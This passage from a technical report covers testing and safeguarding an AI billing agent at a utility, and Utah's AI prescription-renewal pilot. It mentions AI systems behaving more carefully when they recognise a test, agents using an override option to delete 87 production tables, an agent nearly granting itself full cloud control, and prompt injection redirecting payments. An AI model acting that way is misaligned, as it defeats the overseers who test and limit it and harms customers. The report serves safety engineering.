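The risk is that most of the final figure comes from the engineers' opinion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a clean record can have a pessimistic explanation, such as a result check that misses real failures, and that assessors need other evidence to rule this out. Suppose the utility's engineers think there is a 1% chance that their check misses a kind of wrongful disconnection that happens once in 1,000 orders. A million clean runs would not lower that 1%, because the record would look clean either way. Multiplying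 1% by 0.1% gives 0.001%, which is the entire Tier 4 limit. Some of the effort that would go into more runs would be better used to test whether the check catches such failures.

Simulation can generate the missing requests. It is good at exposing faults that are common or easy to imagine, and it can create situations too dangerous to try on real households. However, the bound then applies only to simulated customers, and a simulator, like planted mistakes, covers only the cases somebody thought of.

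### Splitting a failure into stages

A third approach is to divide a rare failure into stages, each common enough to test. Researchers do this when they test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and see whether the agent reaches it.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what such a test proves. Their example comes from a published evaluation in which two Gemini models tried each of four milestones ten times and failed every time. Under their assumptions, this record can show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a certain number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. That number can be 169 or only 10, depending on what a failed attempt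 erases.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Forty tests without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone, from (1 − p)^40 = 0.025. At that rate, the probability that four given attempts all succeed is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. A run of four can start at 166 points within 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one such run is at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185 attempts. But if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, in any positions. The chance of at least four is already 0.8% in ten attempts and exceeds 1% in eleven.

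A wrongful disconnection could be divided in the same way, with "success" meaning that an error gets through:

1. The agent opens the wrong account.
2. It misreads the account as overdue.
3. It overlooks that the household has had no warning letter.
4. It sends the order.

If the agent notices the mistake at the third stage and the case starts afresh, no errors carry over unless the wrong account number stays in the case notes. If it does, the next run begins with the first error already made. The utility can make this less likely by having its software discard an abandoned case completely.

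Testing each stage separately takes far fewer runs than testing complete disconnections. If all Tier 4 writes are disconnections and the agent attempts 1,000 a year, the Tier 4 limit allows a 1% chance of a wrongful disconnection in that year. Testing complete disconnections against that limit takes 299,572 runs. The formula of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues requires 16 clean tests of each stage, or 64 in all, if every failure resets the case, and about 5,300 if no failure does.

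The suspiciously large reduction from 299,572 to 64 comes from multiplying four probabilities, which is valid only if an error at one stage doesn't make the next more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if one hidden cause, present with probability r, makes every attempt succeed, the agent completes two stages with probability r, not the r² that multiplying would give. For the utility, a shared cause could be a garbled customer record that leads the agent into all four errors.

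The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to err at any stage in live use than in the prepared tests, whatever happened earlier in the case. The paper calls this the transport assumption, and the tests don't check it. The assumption fails if the model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues also found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

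Finally, the stages must be the only route to the failure, but a wrongful disconnection can happen in other ways. AGL had the right account when it cut off its customer's power, but the debt on that account should have been cleared, so the failure didn't involve the first stage. Each such route needs its own stages and tests, and the utility can list only the routes that somebody has thought of. It could still use the stage tests to find where the agent is weakest and put a safeguard there.

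## Adding safeguards where testing cannot show the required rate

Ten years of disconnection requests can show at best that the billing agent's error rate is below 0.03%, but the Tier 4 limit is 0.001%. Safeguards can close that gap because the limit counts only wrong orders that aren't stopped before the power goes off.

### Taking away permissions and free-form commands

The most effective safeguard is a credential that doesn't permit the write. If the agent's database login can't change the tariff table, neither a customer message nor a model fault can make the agent change it. The utility should give each tool its own login with only the permissions that tool needs, and the agent should not be able to grant itself more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and an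 automatic check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full control of the cloud account.

Permissions are easy to verify because the list is finite. An engineer logs in to the test system with the agent's credentials, tries every operation the agent shouldn't be able to perform, and confirms that the database rejects each one. Repeating this test automatically every night would expose any permission that somebody later added for another purpose.

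The utility can build narrow tools for the writes the agent does need, instead of letting it send any database command. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in customer-service benchmarks carry out any call with well-formed inputs, even one the policy forbids, without returning an error. The utility's refund tool could accept only a bill number, then calculate the $54 from the corrected reading and return it to the card that paid the bill. The agent could still pick the wrong bill, but it could no longer make up an amount or choose a card.

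In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team for the database-management software Prisma, describes a badly designed tool. When older database tools stopped a destructive command, the error message named the option that would override the warning, and agents used it. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Prisma's new version has no command to reset a database, and its override covers only the deletions listed in the current plan. Madden concedes that an agent with production credentials can bypass any tool, so restricting the tool works only if the agent's credentials are also restricted.

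### Rules checked before a write

Permissions can't express a limit that depends on the case. The agent may order a disconnection, but only for a household that meets certain conditions. A small program can check every order against five of them:

- The account is more than $300 in debt.
- The household received a warning letter at least 14 days ago.
- No payment or relief grant is pending.
- Nobody in the household is on the medical register.
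- The customer has no open complaint.

Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations, and the program should allow only one. A tester can run all 32 in less than a second. The tester can't try every possible date and amount, but can check both sides of each boundary, such as 13 and 14 days. A proof tool such as Dafny tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Nobody can prove this for a language model, which is why existing standards make it easier to assign the grade to a conventional safeguard than to the model.

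The proof covers the program but not the data it reads. If a relief grant arrives and nobody enters it in the billing system, the program finds a debt and no pending grant, and allows the order. It also allows any wrong order that its author didn't think of. So even a proved rule has a miss rate, which the utility has to measure by running the rule on wrong orders that the agent produced in tests.

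### Two systems that enforce a written policy

A utility may have dozens of pages of policy, and turning them into rules by hand takes a long time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to do this for the simulated airline and shop in tau2-bench. Ordinary software then checked each candidate rule, and repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's and 13% of the shop's. For example, the policy required the agent to verify the user's identity before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the identity was verified, including the two lookup tools used to verify it, so no conversation could have started.

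Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on transcripts of agents that had run without them. In a domain used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. Before the utility turns on a new rule, it can test the rule on last year's correct disconnections to see how many it would have refused.

Checking the finished rules takes microseconds and needs no language model. In the airline tasks, the share of write calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The number of calls that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, so the rules mostly removed bad writes. In the shop, the share of violating calls fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

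*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. People first turn the policy into logical formulas, starting from a language model's draft. This took a few hours for each set of tasks. The agent then writes its plan in a restricted programming language, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it violates a formula. If a check fails, the agent gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times. In one experiment with the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call again, because the agent may depart from its plan.

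Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues recorded no violations with their monitor, while each of the four set-ups they compared it with had violations in at least 7% of the tasks in every set. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the monitor blocks calls with the same formulas that define a violation, and the researchers corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. Yu and colleagues used a harder test, measuring violations against a reference version of the policy instead of the rules their system had produced.

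With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the shop tasks under He and colleagues' system, but only 19% of a set of longer tasks involving files and documents. It failed the other 12% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule. Some of those failures may have been omitted writes, but others could be wrong writes, because the formulas describe only the calls and the data passed between them. One formula requires a refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, but it can't ensure that the customer meant that reservation. Such a rule would miss a refund to another customer with the same surname, as would a cap on the refund amount.

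Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in a banking test where text the agent read contained hidden malicious instructions. Their rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent instead paid someone else in the account's history, which the rules allowed. The rules also blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of the tasks with the rules and 79.2% without them.

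Such guarantees depend on the policy being right, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses. *Tether* (2026) describes a way to check the policy. The user states a property that must always hold, and a language model tries to write a proof or find a counterexample. Lean, a proof checker, then checks any proof and rejects it if it is invalid. The utility might ask for proof that no permitted sequence of calls disconnects a household that was on the medical register at the start. That could expose a loophole in which the agent first removes the household from the register and then cuts it off.

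### Previews, transactions and branches

A preview lists the records a write would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 31 of those, the request for approval showed the command but not what it would do. A preview of the billing agent's work should therefore show that the reading will change from 8,410 to 8,140 and that $54 will go back to the card that paid the bill. The tool must then make exactly those changes, and stop if anyone has edited the account since the preview. To verify previews, the utility can compare each one with the changes the result check finds afterwards and treat any difference as a fault.

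A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. The utility's software can correct the reading and record the refund in one transaction, check the result, and undo both if the check fails. This prevents a corrected reading with no refund. Testers can verify this protection by stopping the program after each step and confirming that no partial change remains.

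A transaction normally lasts a few seconds, but a database branch can last for days. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a separate, editable version of a database that shares its unchanged data with the original. An agent can delete 400 duplicate accounts in a branch, and staff can inspect the result before anyone changes the live records. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on Neon, a database service, agents created 20 times as many branches as people and undid changes 50 times as often. *BranchBench* found that heavy branching by agents pushes current systems to their limits, so the utility should test its database with as many branches as it expects the agent to create.

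Neither method can undo anything outside the database, such as a payment or a letter. Those steps should come last, after every check has passed.

### Delays, backups and caps

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. If the agent deletes an account, the software can hide it for 30 days before erasing it. A disconnection can wait two days while the household gets a text message explaining how to object. The delay works only if the agent cannot shorten it.

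Backups need their own credentials and a separate location, or one command can destroy them along with the data, as seems to have happened at PocketOS. The only convincing test of a backup is to restore it. Staff can restore a copy every month, compare it with the live records and record how long the restore took. After 29 successful restores in a row, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten restores would fail.

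Caps limit the damage when one fault repeats. The agent makes about four Tier 4 writes per working day, so a cap of ten a day would rarely block legitimate writes. It would not prevent the first ten wrongful disconnections, but it would stop a faulty agent from disconnecting thousands of households overnight. A tester should send eleven orders in quick succession and then eleven at the same moment, because a program that counts orders one at a time may let several through when they arrive together.

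### Multiplying the failure rates for Tier 4

Suppose the agent gets 1% of its disconnection orders wrong, the rule misses 1% of the wrong orders, and the two-day delay fails to stop 10% of those that remain. The share of orders that do harm is:

**Harmful rate = share wrong × share of those the rule misses × share of those the delay fails to stop**

This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001%, which just meets the Tier 4 limit. None of the three numbers is demanding. If each safeguard fails independently, the utility needs 299 clean runs for the agent, 299 blocked orders for the rule and 29 stopped orders for the delay. That makes 627 in all, compared with 299,572 for the agent alone. (Raising each test to about 98.3% confidence, so that all three results hold together with 95% confidence, brings the total to 855.)

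But suppose that 5% of the agent's errors have a cause that also makes the rule fail, such as an uncredited grant. The rule then misses all of those errors and 1% of the rest, or 5.95% of all errors. The harmful rate rises to about 0.006%, six times the limit. If the same cause also makes the delay fail, the harmful rate rises to about 0.051%. The table applies this calculation to 1,000 orders a year.

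| | Wrong orders per year | Wrong orders past the rule | Harmful disconnections per year | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| 5% of errors also defeat the rule | 10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006% |
| The same 5% also defeat the delay | 10 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.051% |

The last row means a wrongful disconnection about every two years instead of one a century.

Improving the rule barely helps. Even if it caught every error that has no shared cause, the harmful rate in the middle row would still be 0.005%. With these figures for the agent and the delay, the system can meet the required rate only if shared causes account for at most 1% of the agent's errors, however well the rule catches the others.

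In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a similar calculation for agents with several layers of protection. They avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer only on cases that have passed the layers before it. When failures tend to coincide, assuming independence understates the safety of their design, because every layer has to work for the system to be safe. In the utility's case, the same assumption overstates safety, because harm requires every safeguard to fail.

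The method still applies, because testing the rule on errors the agent has really made already accounts for any causes they share. But it is hard to find enough errors. At a 1% error rate, ten years of records would contain about 100 wrong orders. If the rule blocked all of them, the utility could be 95% confident only that it misses less than 3% of wrong orders. The harmful rate could then be 0.003%, three times the limit. The utility therefore has to look for shared causes directly.

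### Looking for shared causes

The best first step is to list everything the agent, the rule and the delay each depend on. Any item that appears twice is a possible shared cause of failure. The agent and the rule probably both read the balance from the billing system, so an uncredited grant causes both to make errors. The rule could check the bank's records for the grant instead.

The agent may also be able to change records that a safeguard relies on. For example, it edits contact details, and the delay depends on a text message reaching the household. A wrong phone number counts only as a Tier 2 error, but it can disable the last protection against a wrongful disconnection months later. If the number has changed within the past year, the utility could also send the warning to the old one. The rule must also take the date of the warning letter from the mailing system, not from the case notes,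 which the agent writes.

People can also be a shared cause of failure. If one analyst misreads the disconnection policy and then writes both the agent's instructions and the rule, both will contain the mistake. A second person should write the rule from the original policy without seeing the instructions. A second language model used to check the first is less independent than it seems. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data and, in such a design, all examine the same plan.

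Once the list is complete, testers can break one item at a time and count how many protections fail. They might remove a credit from an account, delete a household from the register or disconnect the mailing system. If the register is unavailable, the rule should block the order. Programmers often let a request through when a check doesn't respond, so that customers don't have to wait. One outage then removes the rule for every household.

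### How often people catch an agent's errors

Human approval belongs in the same formula as the other safeguards, with a measured miss rate. Companies rarely measure this rate and tend to assume it is low.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic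 was promoting an automatic alternative, so these figures may understate how often people stop dangerous commands at work.

Two other studies from 2026 had better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these overreaching actions. One of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was arguably helpful, and 88% of these people approved it. The 60% figure would be higher if that action were excluded.

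In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an agent, some of which had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. So the utility can't identify careless reviewers by asking how sure they are.

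Human review can also work much better. *For the record*, a literature review on AI-written medical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

| Source | What people reviewed | Share of errors that remained | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands | 86% | 1.2 times |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code | 61% | 1.7 times |
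| Yan | Actions beyond the user's request | 40% | 2.5 times |
| *For the record* | Medical notes | 12% | 8 times |

The tasks are too different to rank these reviewers, but none of them would come close to the 1,000-fold reduction needed to bring a 1% error rate down to 0.001%.

Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A reviewer at the utility should therefore be able to reject an order with one click and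 write the explanation later.

The bias can be small. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. Both groups had made their own identification before seeing the AI's, which may have helped. The utility could similarly have a clerk examine the account and decide whether to disconnect it before seeing the agent's proposal.

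Giving reviewers more information can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT that was deliberately wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on evaluations by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The improvement is modest, and a green light on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

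Reviewers and automatic checks also tend to miss the same errors. Anthropic ran its classifier, a model that judges each command, on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it stopped 937. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that the classifier had a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Human reviewers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If the reviewers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. A utility that measured its reviewers on all errors and then placed them behind a classifier could therefore greatly overestimate how many of the remaining errors they would catch.

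### Planting known errors

Hsu and colleagues would measure reviewers by planting wrong proposals among the ones they review. These should come from errors the agent made in testing, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. If a rule checks proposals before the reviewers do, the planted errors should be ones the rule missed. Reviewers should also receive them at all hours, including the end of a shift.

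If reviewers stop 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. **A reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces harm by only a factor of five.** In the Tier 4 example with a shared cause, that lowers the harmful rate from 0.006% to about 0.0012%, still slightly over the limit. A second, independent reviewer would reduce harm by another factor of five, but two clerks who look at the same screen with the same missing credit will probably both approve.

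Planting errors can change the test's result. If one proposal in 20 is a planted error and the agent's own error rate is one in 1,000, reviewers may stay more alert than they would without the test. The utility could keep planting errors permanently, so that the measured catch rate stays the same as the real one. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of an occasional reminder wears off quickly.

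### Whether people should approve every write

One reason to have a person approve every write is that people can catch errors no rule covers. A clerk who reads the customer's email may notice that the refund is going to a different customer with the same name. Approval also makes a named person responsible for each write, and the law sometimes requires human review. Anthropic now uses a classifier in place of most approvals by default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

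The argument against approval is that it takes a lot of staff time and becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. In Yan's study, people spent about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, reviewing a million writes a year would take 2,200 hours, slightly more than one full-time job, and reviewers might miss 40% of the errors. Careful review takes longer. *For the record* gives an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft medical note, and at that rate a million writes would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 full-time jobs. The utility would then save little by using an agent. People who face too many requests also find ways around them. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking.

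Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough. Yan had a second group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But most of their rules only told the agent to ask, and when it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people who saw every request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who tire over a session and concluded that fewer requests help only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter.

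Approval requests also need to be worth reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that each one show whether the action can be undone. Users could also approve a whole plan at once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as an existing design. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them.

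For the billing agent, which writes staff should approve in advance depends largely on how many there are in each tier. Reviewing all 1,000 Tier 4 writes at 4.5 minutes each would take 75 hours a year, which is worthwhile for any reduction in wrongful disconnections. This would be similar to having physicians review prescription renewals in Utah. Approving all 50,000 refunds would take 3,750 hours, or two full-time jobs. But if errors cluster as in the earlier example, about half of the wrong refunds are among the 5% that go to customers with two accounts at one address. Staff could review just those 2,500 in under 190 hours. Case notes and most contact changes don't justify approval in advance, and the utility would learn more about the agent with less work by checking a random sample afterwards.

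## Releasing the agent in stages and testing it again after changes

An acceptance test uses copied data and a dummy payment service, so the billing agent's first real refund may still go wrong. The utility can limit the damage by releasing the agent in four stages. In the first, software records the writes the agent proposes but doesn't carry them out. In the second, a person approves each write before it takes effect. In the third, the agent writes without approval and staff review every write afterwards. In the fourth, staff review only a sample.

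The table gives possible rules for refunds, assuming that safeguards catch and reverse 90% of wrong refunds and the agent is therefore allowed to get up to 0.1% wrong. At that limit, a test that allows one failure requires 4,740 refunds, or about five weeks of live requests.

| Stage | Entry condition | Stopping rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals recorded only | A pass in the acceptance test | A second wrong proposal in 4,740 refunds | Error rate on current requests |
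| Approval before each refund | A pass in the first stage and a measured catch rate for reviewers | A second wrong proposal in 4,740 refunds, or any refund that differs from the approved one | Whether the live tools do what staff approved |
| Review after each refund | A pass in the second stage and a tested way to reverse refunds | A fourth harmful refund in three months | Rate of harmful refunds with the safeguards working |
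| Review of a sample | Three months of later review without reaching the stopping rule, and nightly checks of the payment ledger | A fifth harmful refund in twelve months | Trends in common errors, but little about rare ones |

While software only records the agent's proposals, staff handle the requests as before and the utility compares the two sets of refunds. If staff get 0.5% wrong, they will make about 24 errors in 4,740 refunds, while a good agent makes one at most. Most disagreements will then be staff errors, and counting them all against the agent would fail it unfairly. A third person should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. This stage doesn't test whether the agent would ask the right questions, because it works from information that staff obtained from the customer. It also doesn't test how the agent handles the results of its own writes,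 such as a lost confirmation that could lead it to pay twice.

Approval exposes the second kind of fault, but the measured error rate understates the true one because reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 80% of wrong proposals, an agent whose true error rate is exactly at the limit passes 11% of the time instead of 5%.

Reviewing every refund afterwards for three months takes about 940 hours (12,500 refunds at 4.5 minutes each). An agent at the limit of 0.01% harmful refunds has only about a 4% chance of reaching four in that period, so the stopping rule rarely removes an acceptable agent. But three months without a harmful refund shows only that the rate is below 0.024%, and that bound is more than twice the limit.

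Case notes can go through the stages in days, because there are many of them and errors do little harm. Disconnections should stay at the approval stage permanently, because the household would already be disconnected by the time of a later review.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant, began a staged release in Utah in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Its AI renews prescriptions for patients who have run out of refills. The state agreed not to enforce some of the licensing rules that reserve this decision for people.

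The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the old prescription. Doctronic's software checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines and allergies. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply of any of about 190 drugs. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

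Published descriptions of the review phases conflict. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 reviewed later. The second account matches the signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025:

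1. For the first 250 patients overall, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later amended the first phase so that each group of medicines advances separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A group now advances after 250 prescriptions, with the office's approval. This probably explains the reports of 250 prescriptions per drug class. The office lists no change to the 1,000 later reviews.

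The amendment improves the test. A sample of 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug, and error-free results with allergy tablets are poor evidence that the agent will handle blood thinners correctly.

The contract's main weakness is that it sets no minimum for any of the rates Doctronic must report, which are how often the AI approves a renewal, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Stopping the pilot is also a matter of judgement, since the state can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription, and both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study.

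Utah's later agreements are stricter. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams to new patients.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | All reviewed afterwards | Then | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None |
| Doctronic, as amended | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | No published change | No published change | None published |
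| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

The Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the Nolla patient counts come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the prescription or send the patient to a physician.

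These pass marks are still lenient, because they apply to the observed rate and make no allowance for chance. Legion's AI passes its first phase with up to four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%. If physicians disagreed with 3% of its decisions in the long run, it would have a 13% chance of passing.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

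Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives the number of cases. The original first phase covered only 250 patients, so a total in the low hundreds seems likely. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement would probably be between 86% and 94%.

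Even if physicians had found no errors in 250 cases, the result would have shown little about rare errors, because the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one renewal in 83. Finishing the second phase without an error would lower that upper limit to 0.24%.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91%, because accepting either physician's approval can only raise the rate of agreement. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Suppose each physician wrongly approves 30% of the unsafe renewals they see. Of 100 unsafe renewals, the first physician would approve 30 and pass on 70, and the second would approve 21 of those. The AI would be counted as agreeing with a physician on 51 unsafe renewals instead of 30. A fairer method would give a random sample of all cases to two physicians who can't see each other's answers.

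The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the physician may not have known that the patient was dizzy. The AI and the physician would then both approve the renewal, and the error would count as agreement. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be strong evidence if they had assessed the patients separately, but agreement based on the same incomplete notes doesn't show that the notes were adequate.

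The AI seems to err towards caution. When it sent a case to a physician for clinical reasons instead of renewing, physicians considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious 31%. About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic rated the risk in its reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate at worst. This suggests the known disagreements were not dangerous, but it does not cover errors that both the AI and the physician missed.

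### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who get refills without one can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

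The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state could also change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

The reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't show whether evidence from that phase can justify the next one, in which a patient may take the medicine before a physician sees the case. The mention of benchmarks is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the signed contract gives no numbers for them.

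In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted part of the criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A full health record can show a failing kidney or a recent hospital stay that a dispensing record omits, and the office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic illness. It still recommended that Doctronic only encourage, not require, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. A requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information.

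The office also proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. Doctronic was to delete the clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital have since been removed from the list. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) was still urging the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

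The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### After the October 2026 expansion

In October, Utah added three pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover acne prescriptions by Nolla, refills by August AI, and pelvic-floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness. The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not begun by 8 October (ASCO AI in Oncology). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

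Under the stopping rule for Nolla and Expect Fitness, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians immediately go back to reviewing every case. The medical board now has a working group that examines proposals with the state.

It is less clear how far Doctronic has progressed. Fierce Healthcare reported seven months into the pilot that it was still in the first phase. The agreement was due to end in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has to decide on any continuation, but does not record a decision.

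### Changes that void earlier results

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some refusals too cautious. That could help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one sent to a physician. The 91% agreement rate covers only renewals that the old system recommended, so it does not apply to those cases.

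Small changes to the billing agent can have the same effect:

| What changes | How it could cause errors | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model counts the red decimal digits on a meter as whole units | Tests for every tier, then the release stages |
| Prompt | A new sentence about late fees leads the agent to refund fees that customers owe | The whole stored test, plus new requests about fees |
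| Tool | The refund tool starts to expect cents, so an entry of 54 pays $0.54 | Tests of every write that uses the tool |
| Database layout | A second address column appears and the agent edits the wrong one | Tests of every write that uses the table |
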